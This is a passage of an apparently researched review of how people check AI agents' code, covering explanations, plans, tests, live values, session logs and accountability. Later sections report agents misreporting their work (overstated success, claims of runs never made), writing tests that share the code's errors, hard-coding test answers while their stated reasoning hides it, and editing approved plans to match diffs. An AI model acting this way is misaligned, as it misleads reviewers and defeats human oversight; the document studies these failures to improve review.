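| Agreed with the verdict | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Average seconds per pull request | 164 | 148 | 166 |

Participants trusted the system most with the fullest explanations but agreed with it most when they saw only the comments. After correction for multiple comparisons, two differences were significant: trust was higher with the fullest explanations than with the bare verdict, and agreement was higher with only the comments than with the bare verdict. The difference in agreement between the two kinds of explanation was not significant, nor were the differences in time.

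The study can't show that comments help people make better decisions, because the AI's verdict always matched the project's actual decision on the pull request. A participant who judged every verdict carefully and one who accepted them all could both score 100%. As with an approval rate, the scores could distinguish them only if some verdicts differed from the project's decision.

Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may have led people to question the AI more, which could mean their trust was better judged. Participants' written reasons offer some support for this, since all the remarks expressing doubt about the AI's reasoning came from the condition with inline explanations. One participant accepted a change that the AI recommended rejecting, because the AI's arguments seemed to contradict its conclusion. But every AI verdict in the study matched the project's decision,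 so disagreeing with the AI always counted as a mistake. The same skepticism might be valuable when the AI is wrong. To find out, Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that combines the three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed verdicts.

Their experiment also shuffled the tasks incorrectly, so some pull requests appeared more often with one level of explanation than with another. Part of the difference in agreement may therefore come from the pull requests rather than the explanations.

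*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found little sign that AI reviewers judge code better when they have to explain themselves. They accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to provide an explanation and a fix. When they correctly rejected a program, the explanation nearly always identified the actual bug, according to other models that graded it. Explanations that accurate could save a developer a lot of searching, and she could run the proposed fix against the tests. But the researchers did not measure whether human reviewers made better decisions with them.

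### Short explanations attached to the code

Most of the explanations discussed so far were separate from the code, so readers had to work out which sentence described which line. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that places short labels beside AI-generated code. When a completion tool suggests a single line, Ivie shows a label beneath each important expression. For longer suggestions, it describes each block in the margin, and programmers can point at a line to see its parts explained. The labels appear automatically and disappear once the programmer accepts the suggestion.

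In the shipping fix, a label under the comparison might read "true at $50 and above". If the code still had the bug, the label would read "true only above $50". An engineer who knew the shop's terms could spot the bug faster from that label than from the wrong symbol in the code. A vaguer label, such as "checks whether the order qualifies", would not help her because it would be accurate in both cases.

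Yan and colleagues tested Ivie with 32 programmers, nearly all graduate students. Each wrote two short pieces of image-processing code with a library most barely knew. They used Ivie for one task and a chatbot in the editor for the other, both with explanations from GPT-3.5. After each task, they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the generated code.

| | Ivie | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 90.2% | 65.0% |
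| Seconds per answer | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Minutes spent looking at generated code | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The differences in accuracy and speed were significant, but the difference in time spent looking at the code was not. Participants also found Ivie less distracting and said the task took less mental effort. The improvement is large for such a simple change, and it fits the theory that people use explanations that take little effort to read. Many participants still valued the chatbot because it could answer follow-up questions.

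The experiment measured whether programmers understood what the code did, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Understanding should help them spot errors, because nobody can compare code with a requirement without knowing what the code does. But an engineer who understands the line will still approve it if she doesn't know that orders of exactly $50 should ship free. The labels can also be wrong. Yan and colleagues checked 100 explanations for two common commands and judged 97 correct. They warn that an error could lead a programmer to misunderstand the code, which would defeat the purpose of the tool.

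### The reasons human reviewers give

Human reviewers often don't explain their comments. Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Explanations*, examined 793 review comments from five open-source projects run by Google, after filtering out comments that were unlikely to be useful. They counted any reason why the code needed to change as an explanation. Of the comments, 42% contained a suggestion without an explanation, 38% contained both, 10% only an explanation and 10% neither.

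Many suggestions, such as spelling corrections, need no explanation. But what seems obvious to the reviewer may not be obvious to the author. In one case, a reviewer wrote only "Let's remove this", and the author had to ask why before making the change.

Widyasari and colleagues sorted a sample of 298 explanations into seven kinds. The examples here are invented comments on the shipping fix:

| Kind of reason | Share | Example |
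|---|---|---|
| A problem in the code | 40% | "This still charges for delivery at exactly $50." |
| A benefit of the suggestion | 25% | "A named constant would be easier to update." |
| A rule or principle | 10% | "Our style guide doesn't allow bare numbers here." |
| A personal opinion | 9% | "I find this variable name confusing." |
| A future consequence | 3% | "We may want a different threshold in each country." |
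| A similar example | 13% for this and the next kind | "The cart page already uses 'at least 50'." |
| A scenario to test | (see above) | "Try a $55 order with a $5 discount." |

Experienced reviewers explained themselves no more often than novices, but they gave a wider range of reasons. Novices more often just pointed out the problem.

The author can check some of these reasons more easily than others. She can run the scenario, look up the rule and open the cart page, but she can only agree or disagree with an opinion. By the cost theory, reasons she can check should be the most useful, but Widyasari and colleagues did not measure whether any kind led to better decisions. They found that ChatGPT rewrote comments to give a requested kind of reason in 88 of 90 cases, so an AI reviewer could easily give a scenario to test instead of a general description.

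### What reviewers like and what helps them

People tend to prefer explanations that are full, fluent and easy to read, but those qualities are not evidence that an explanation improves decisions. The experiment with factual questions, in which some of the AI's answers came with links to three sources, shows this most directly. Participants caught 31.8% of the wrong answers when they had only the links, compared with 21.8% when they had neither links nor an explanation. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of this benefit. Participants then caught only 23.1% of the wrong answers, yet they rated the AI's justification for wrong answers much higher than with links alone (5.44 compared with 3.90 out of 7).

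The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources a language model provides. They also helped, even though participants opened them only about a quarter of the time. Participants who opened them caught 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, but people who open sources may be more careful anyway. For the shipping fix, the equivalent would be a link to the shop's published terms, so that a reviewer could check the rule without relying on the agent's account of it.

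People may dislike what helps them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment on deliberate friction in which participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses between review tools by asking its developers which they prefer could therefore pick the less effective one.

There is evidence that three features improve decisions: highlighted routes in hard mazes, links to accurate sources, and risk scores, which helped reviewers find more faults when the scores were right. Of these, only the risk scores were tested with code. Ivie's labels are promising because they improved understanding, but nobody has shown that they help people reject wrong code. Inline explanations of a verdict have so far been shown only to increase trust, and comments on assertions have not helped even when accurate.

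Developers seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong, so they can't easily tell from their own work how explanations affect their judgment. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people, 115 of whom had accepted AI-written code later found to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read code more carefully reported fewer such cases and were less likely to accept code because it "looks right". These are self-reports, and people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes. The researchers concluded that respondents lacked feedback on whether their checking worked, rather than discipline. A clear explanation can make that problem worse, because a reviewer who feels she understands a change has less reason to look for cases that break it.

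## Plans, tests and run results that reviewers can check

A reviewer who gets only a description of the shipping fix has to decide whether to believe it. She can do more with a plan she can correct before the agent writes any code, a test she can run, or a screenshot of the checkout page for an order of exactly $50. These take little effort to check, but they are evidence only if they would have looked different if the code had been wrong.

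### Approving a plan before any code exists

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the codebase and writes a plan for the change. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where they have made bypass mode available.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* recommends that a plan cover the files that will change, the order of the work, the risks, and the tests that will prove the change works. A plan for the shipping fix might contain:

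- **Files:** the checkout's delivery rule and its tests.
- **Order:** add a test for a $50 order, confirm that it fails, then change the comparison.
- **Risks:** the cart page has its own "more than 50" check.
- **Proof:** the new test passes, and so do the existing ones.

An engineer can see from this that the agent has identified the cart page but doesn't plan to change it. She can tell the agent to include the page, or open the plan in a text editor and add the file herself. Anthropic also suggests asking the agent which step is riskiest and which alternatives it rejected, and revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could carry it out.

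When a reviewer approves a plan, she chooses between reviewing each edit and letting the tool edit in auto mode. If she chooses auto mode, this may be her last decision before she sees a finished diff.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which may well be true, but there are several other possible explanations.

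The menu option for declining a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes a plan but wants one more test would choose this option. Anthropic doesn't define "reject", so the 39% rejection figure may include many requests for small revisions.

A plan also combines many decisions. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each as rarely as they refuse single actions, they would still reject 39% of plans:

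1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

Users may also change their minds. An engineer who asked for free shipping at $50 might see the plan and decide to move the threshold to a settings page instead. Plans may also be wrong more often than requests to run a test, because the agent writes them when it has the least information about what the user wants. People who choose plan mode probably want to review the work.

Some of these explanations are good news, since people who change their minds early keep the agent from writing the wrong code. But the rejection rate can't be used to measure what share of bad plans people catch. Anthropic would have to plant faults in plans to measure that, as it did with dangerous commands.

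### How the work drifts from the plan

An agent may not follow a plan even after a reviewer has approved it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but with three of the four models, the agent tended to skip reproducing the bug.

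The researchers suspect that a plan loses influence as the session fills up with file contents and error messages. With every model, the agent fixed more bugs when the plan was repeated every five steps, which fits that explanation. But departing from the plan sometimes helped. In some cases, an agent following the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept trying to make it pass, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and fixed the bug.

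These were generic workflows rather than plans that a person had approved for a particular change, and the models were not the strongest available. But agents also don't always follow the instructions that developers write for their own projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 such instructions with agents' commits and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents always followed many of the instructions and never followed many others.

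Anthropic saves the approved plan in the repository as "plan.md". It then uses an AI review to compare the diff with the plan, because a reviewer who has only the diff open would not notice a missing step. If the work has to depart from the plan, the plan should change in the same commit.

That last rule creates a loophole, because an agent that skips the cart page can also delete it from the plan, and the diff will then match. The comparison is more useful if it uses the plan that a person approved, or if a person must also approve changes to the plan.

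### TiCoder: asking about the cases where programs disagree

A plan can leave out the same detail as the request. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool called TiCoder that looks for such details by comparing several possible programs:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
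3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
5. It discards the programs that conflict with her answer, and repeats the last two steps if necessary.
6. It returns the remaining programs, along with the tests she approved.

To find the most useful test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits the programs in half scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0.

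Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", which doesn't settle what to do with duplicates. Suppose the model writes five programs, three that keep duplicates and two that drop them:

| Test | Keep duplicates (3) | Drop duplicates (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3] | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2] | Pass | Fail | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

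The user would agree with the first test whichever rule she had in mind, so her answer wouldn't eliminate any programs. If she answers "no" to the second, TiCoder discards the three programs that return [2, 2]. In another version of the tool, she supplies the correct output herself. If she types [2], TiCoder discards every program that returns anything else.

For the shipping rule, some candidates might use ">" and others ">=". They would give different results for an order of exactly $50, so TiCoder could ask the user about that case without knowing the shop's terms. If every candidate used ">", they would give the same result for every order, and TiCoder might never ask about it.

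### What happened when 15 people used it

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three short tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Every task included four faulty programs from the model and a correct one. Participants were asked to pick out the correct program, if there was one. With TiCoder, they first answered questions about two tests, and their answers removed some of the programs.

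| | No questions | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Among the gains in correctness, only the one from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load, while the differences in time could be due to chance. Having fewer programs to choose from can't explain the whole improvement, because someone guessing would be right 20% of the time with five programs, 25% with four and 33% with three.

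People were better at recognizing a correct output than at producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

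The experiment gave TiCoder favorable conditions. The researchers chose tests that would each eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, and a real tool may not find such tests. They also ran a larger simulation in which a reference program answered every question correctly. After one question about a proposed output, the share of tasks that an older version of GPT-4 got right on its first suggestion rose from 67% to 82%. The 82% figure is an upper limit because real users make mistakes.

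### Turning requests into specifications

Lahiri wants to extend this approach well beyond short functions. His research program, "intent formalization", aims to translate what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. The simplest are tests, which cover individual cases. Next are assertions, which state a general rule. More rigorous specifications let a computer prove that the rule holds for every possible input. The most complete specifications have enough detail for software to generate the program from them.

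Lahiri cites early successes at several of these levels. Assertions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects. Another system turned written standards into verified programs for reading 20 network data formats.

The main difficulty is that only the user can judge whether a specification matches what she wants. Experts had rated one specification as strong for a function that returns the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out duplicates. But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include the shared elements.

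An automatic check can find this kind of gap. It starts with a known correct case, such as inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with output [2, 3], and confirms that the specification accepts it. It then changes the output, for example to an empty list, and tests whether the specification rejects it. The specification here wrongly accepts the empty list. Someone still has to supply the correct cases, so the check reduces the user's work but doesn't replace her judgment.

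People may also find concrete cases the easiest kind of specification to judge. TiCoder's users judged the proposed outputs correctly, while the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions. The tasks and participants differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Most of the successes involve small, self-contained programs. Lahiri lists seven open problems, including how to specify a change to existing software and how to choose the few questions most worth a user's time. A specification for the shipping fix would have to cover both the new behavior at $50 and everything in the checkout that should stay the same.

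### Reading the tests before the code

Once a pull request includes tests, someone has to check those too. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied whether it helps to read them first. In an online experiment, 93 developers reviewed changes to a small game in which the researchers had planted faults. Some saw the tests first, some saw the code first, and some saw only the code. The table shows the average share of faults they found:

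| | Tests first | Code first | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in the code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |

Compared with reviewers who started with the code, those who started with the tests found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests but less than half the share of maintainability problems in the code, such as misleading names. Both differences were statistically significant, and they suggest that people examine most closely what they read first. The order made no statistically significant difference to the other results, including review time.

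Reviewers who never saw the tests found about as many bugs in the code as those who did. But the trade-off may favor reading tests first when an agent has written the change, because a bug in a test can hide a bug in the code if the team relies mainly on passing tests. A linter or an AI reviewer can also catch many misleading names.

Few developers start a review with the tests. In a survey of 103 people, 18% always or almost always did. Some respondents considered tests less important or expected them to be badly written, and others followed their review tool's file order. A tool could therefore change many reviewers' habits just by listing the tests first.

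### Seeing the code run

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built an editor that runs suggested code immediately and shows the values each line produces (*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, 2023). The values update when the user changes a line. With the shipping rule, the user could enter a $50 order and see that the comparison is false.

The researchers gave 17 people, mostly students, two tasks with five AI suggestions each. Eight people had the live values, while the other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see any values. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions settled ties correctly. Three people without live values accepted a faulty suggestion, including one who relied on a comment stating that the code settled ties alphabetically. Five of the eight with live values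 found the problem by noticing that two pairs had the same count.

In the other task, which used a table of data, three people without live values ran out of time before they could judge the suggestions. Nobody with live values had this problem on either task. The researchers conclude that live values can reduce overreliance, but with so few people the difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.21 for both). Live values significantly reduced mental effort in the data task.

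Live values also depend on the input, so someone still has to think of trying exactly $50. TiCoder's search for disagreements could help with that.

### What teams ask agents to attach

It used to take too long to document every fix in this way, but an agent can do it as part of the job. Grebenyuk (2026), in *Bring Receipts*, a post by a developer of iPhone apps, describes what he requires before he will look at an agent's pull request. He wants to be able to verify it within a minute without building the app. For the shipping fix, his requirements would produce roughly this evidence:

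| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The fault reproduced on the old version | The shop charges for delivery at $50 | Whether the shop should |
| A test that fails without the fix | The fix changes the result of the test | Whether the expected result is right |
| Screenshots before and after | What a customer with this order sees | Other orders and other pages |
| A video with the steps and logs | What the agent did to get the result | Anything it did not try |

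The agent has to stop if it can't reproduce the fault, so that it doesn't try to fix something that was never broken in the way the report described. Similarly, a test that passes both with and without the fix is no evidence that the fix did anything.

Grebenyuk merges some low-risk changes on this evidence without reading the code. One was a layout fix for right-to-left languages, where the screenshots showed nearly everything that mattered. He acknowledges that screenshots don't show what else a diff changed, so a script checks each diff and raises the risk rating the agent assigned if the change affects critical areas, shared code or existing tests.

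### When the agent wrote both the code and the test

An agent can supply all of this evidence for a wrong change. Suppose the shop applies its $50 free-delivery threshold before discounts, but the agent assumes it applies after them. The agent finds that a $52 order with a $5 discount ships free and reports this as a fault. It writes a test that expects a delivery charge, watches it fail, changes the code and watches it pass. The screenshots and logs are genuine, but the shop now charges some customers for delivery that should be free.

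*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed independent checks. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's own checks shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, the agent misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. Other tests were too lenient. One allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed.

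Models seem to write worse tests after seeing faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept those with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, versus 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

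Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a poor substitute for checking the tests' expected results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on buggy code is a weak predictor of whether the tests will detect the bug. The test with the $52 order runs the whole delivery rule, but its expected charge is wrong.

A team can make the tests more independent by having a separate session write them from the request before any code exists. These tests would still miss three-quarters of the harder faults, by Konstantinou and colleagues' figures, and many would also be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), which recommends writing tests from the description, reports that only 35% to 51% of one model's tests on a set of realistic tasks were valid. Its method keeps tests that agree with several candidate programs,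 but this can't remove a misunderstanding that the tests and the programs share.

More detailed instructions help only somewhat. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models a description of the intended behavior and inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the models didn't have to find those inputs, much of the remaining difficulty was probably in working out the correct output for them.

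The expected answers should therefore come from outside the agent's work where possible. Existing tests can supply some of them, as long as the agent can't edit those tests unnoticed. For the shipping fix, the best source is the shop's published terms, together with someone who knows the rule on discounts. The agent could list the shipping charge it expects on orders of $49.99, exactly $50, and $52 with a $5 discount. A colleague from the sales team could spot the mistake in the third without reading any code.

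## Records of how the code was made and who answers for it

An agent chooses which evidence to attach to a pull request, but its session log also includes what it left out. For the shipping fix, the log might show that the agent never opened the shop's published terms and so guessed its rule on discounts.

### What a session leaves behind

In each step of a session, the agent's model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a file search or a test run, and receives the result. Researchers call the whole sequence a trajectory. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, compared what trajectories contain with eleven things that reviewers want to know. Applied to the shipping fix, some of their matches would look like this:

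| Reviewer's question | What the log can show | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a bug? | A $50 order failed before the first edit | Whether the shop wants it to ship free |
| What else did the agent try? | An edit it made and then undid | Whether the abandoned version was better |
| Did it check related code? | A search found the cart page, but the agent never opened it | Whether the cart page needs the same change |
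| Does the fix work? | Which tests ran after the last edit, and who wrote them | Whether they cover the right cases |
| What wrote the code? | The agent, the model and the request | – |

The researchers rated only the last of these questions as fully answerable from a log. A log can't show which colleague has the expertise to review the change.

Reviewers seldom see most of the record of how code was made. According to Estes and colleagues, a typical agent-written pull request consists of the diff and the agent's description, often without the history. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Autocomplete* that the editor panels of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Kilo Code similarly showed the finished code but little about how the agent had arrived at it. Some agents add a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message by default, as Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) note in *We Permit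 the Use of AI, but [...]*. That line applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines an agent wrote and which an engineer corrected.

A fuller record would help only if it were complete, its explanations were faithful, and a reviewer could use it in the few minutes she has.

### What a log misses

The list of commands and results is the most dependable part of a log, because software records it as the agent works. The reasoning may be missing. OpenAI does not make its models' reasoning tokens public, as *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) points out, so an outside reviewer can read only the reasoning in the model's visible messages. A log also starts with the request, so if the sales team settled the discount rule in a meeting, the log won't contain it unless someone told the agent. Estes and colleagues also recommend that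 teams remove passwords and internal addresses before posting any of a log on a pull request.

A shortened log can mislead if it drops the order of events. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the final version of the file. A summary reading "tests passed" would not show this. Estes and colleagues therefore propose listing only the checks that ran after the last edit, and noting whether the agent wrote or changed them between runs.

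### How often agents misreport their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had given developers in real sessions and compared each with the session log up to that point. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

A user asked an agent to fix missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when needed. After a restart, the user got the same errors, because the code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69% overstated success in this way. Dealing with such a problem took the user 4.3 more turns on average.

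Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, report a much lower figure. Of 23,247 pull requests by five agents, 1.7% had a description that clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the mismatches the researchers classified by hand, the most common problem (45%) was a description of a change that was not in the diff.

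The two studies mostly differ in what they count. Gong and colleagues gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part of the score measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, the second whether the kinds of files it mentions were changed, and the third whether its wording fits the type of task. A total below 0.61 counted as a mismatch. If a description mentions new tests and the diff has none, the second part could fall to zero, which would limit the total to 0.6. But a description could get a perfect score and still misstate the charge for an order of exactly $50.

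In a hand-checked sample of 600, this method missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for both errors gives a clear-mismatch rate of about 2.4%, if the sample was typical. The method also excludes partial mismatches, and it can't detect a false "all tests pass" because it doesn't use the log. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their diffs, but its method, measuring how similar the two texts are, has the same weakness. A reviewer can probably trust an agent's description of which files changed much more than its statement that the change works.

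Projects merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. This is weak evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway.

Agents seem to do better on small, well-defined tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most setups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps that the researcher could check.

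### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reason

A model's stated reasoning can omit how it produced its code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, on programming tasks with visible tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing those tests, the model often stored the expected answers in a table instead of solving the problem, while its reasoning described only generic debugging. Other training methods made the model mention the table in its reasoning more often, but did not necessarily stop the model from using it.

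Larger models have similar problems. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to source documents they have been told to follow. GPT-4o usually didn't mention in its reasoning that it had departed from a source. In 65% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model instead argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. That reasoning looks responsible, and a reader can only tell that the model replaced its task by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction. A record for reviewers should therefore include the exact request. Neither experiment used a current coding agent, so the rates may differ in practice.

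Reasoning can still help a reviewer who treats it as a list of claims to check. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an incorrect patch. The agent had reasoned that the existing code already handled every numbered email field, but the code handled only the first two. A reviewer could check that claim against the code whether or not it caused the error. Similarly, the statement "the threshold applies after discounts" in the log of the shipping fix would give its reviewer something specific to ask the sales team about.

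### Making the record short enough to use

Raw logs are often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues propose a program that uses fixed rules to extract a short summary, in which every item cites a step in the log. A second program confirms that the step exists and contains the quoted text. It may not confirm the conclusion someone drew from that step. Fixed rules can compare "tests pass" with the recorded test runs, but a looser claim such as "handles all edge cases" needs a model or a person to judge it.

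Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a model-based check that compares each claim in a report with the log. On 419 reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A tool could use FaithDetector to mark the two or three sentences in a description that a reviewer should doubt.

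CopilotLens, a design described by Ye and colleagues, explains a change after the agent has finished. Its first level lists each changed file with a short summary of the change's purpose, and clicking a file opens the code. If the developer asks, a second level analyzes one change against the whole codebase. It links to existing functions, classes and documents that probably influenced the code, identifies the conventions the code follows, and can suggest alternatives with their trade-offs. For the shipping fix, a link to the cart page's own "more than 50" check would be valuable.

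Ye and colleagues present this as the agent's "thought process", but an AI reconstructs it afterwards. The list of influences may include files the agent never opened. The tool could reduce this problem by marking which listed files appear in the log. Ye and colleagues have built a working prototype but left its formal evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

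No published experiment seems to have given human reviewers an agent's session log and measured whether they made better decisions. Estes and colleagues plan one in which reviewers will see the diff alone, the raw log or an extracted summary, and the main measure will be how often they approve incorrect changes. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) studies code review informed by logs, but its controlled comparisons measure cost and how much of a reference set of findings the reviews cover.

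Results with AI reviewers suggest caution about giving reviewers the full record. Estes and colleagues cite work by Guo and others in which the full log did not give the best balance between catching wrong patches and rejecting correct ones, and another study in which an agent's reasoning misled the model checking its patch. Anthropic's auto mode classifier also did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool output. The prompt may be the safest thing to add first. It is usually short, and reviewers in a study by Khojah and colleagues used it as a statement of what the code should do.

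### When the named author has not understood the code

Even a perfect log shows only who typed the request, not whether anyone understood the resulting code. Suppose an engineer requests a shipping fix in one sentence, a colleague approves it between meetings, and the fix overcharges customers. Both people are formally responsible for the fix even though neither can explain its discount rule.

Melo (2026) argues in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* that holding a person responsible is fair and effective only when that person also has control. If an agent spreads a task over more steps than a developer can realistically inspect, the developer may become what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", meaning the human nearest to a larger system, who takes the blame when it fails.

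Review by a colleague normally spreads responsibility for code. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran four focus groups with 23 more. Focus group participants described code as a shared responsibility once a colleague had approved it. "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author," one said. Responsibility was no longer shared in this way when ChatGPT reviewed participants' own code. They generally thought its feedback was good, but said that nobody can hold a model accountable and that they had no reputation to protect in front of it. A follow-up, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), found that engineers still felt accountable after an AI review, but to their own professional standards rather than to their peers.

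The focus groups used a model from early 2024, always held the AI review second, and did not measure whether anyone wrote worse code. Participants took pride in code they had written. An engineer who submits an agent's code after an AI review may not feel that pride or have a colleague who shares the responsibility.

### Ownership, disclosure and triage

The simplest rule for who answers for code is "you merge it, you own it". Open-source projects usually apply this to the person who submits the change. Hora and colleagues examined 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 43% hold the human contributor responsible, while none says that contributors are not responsible. Two-thirds also require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it. Without this requirement, assigning responsibility doesn't make anyone more likely to find faults. At least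 one project, gemini-voyager, tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line.

Only about 12% of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects had an AI policy that the researchers could find. Of those policies, 49% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, so roughly 6% of the projects require disclosure. The rules also conflict. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add. Requests, a widely used Python library, requires contributors to delete AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line. The Linux kernel stopped requiring the model's name to avoid giving companies free advertising.

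Disclosure can help a project trace code later, for example if a model turns out to have copied some of its training data. It helps the reviewer less, because labels have had mixed effects on people's decisions and disclosing that Claude wrote the code doesn't show whether the contributor has read it.

Triage makes the submitter do more of the checking before a reviewer starts. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 67% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they want tests to pass before they review an AI-written pull request, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. One respondent called it unfair if a submission "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". If a pull request's description is vague, 65% are more likely to postpone or skip the review. When they suspect a newcomer has submitted AI output without much thought,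 56% first ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding.

Agents can write clear descriptions too, so triage works best when it depends on something harder to delegate. Respondents gave the most weight to how newcomers respond to feedback, and very little to their GitHub profiles. But a submitter can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot. Strict entry rules can also turn away people who are still learning. Research cited in the paper found that one-time contributors' merge rate was about 18% lower than expected as AI contributions grew, though worse submissions may explain part of that. The survey measured what reviewers want, and nobody has tested whether triage reduces the number of faults that get through.

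Of these approaches, triage does the most to make someone understand the code before it merges. Before the engineer asks for a review, a company could require her to explain in her own words what a customer with an order of exactly $50 should pay and where that rule comes from. If managers set a pace that leaves her no time to find out, by Melo's argument they too should answer for the overcharged customers.

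## Measuring whether the safeguards work

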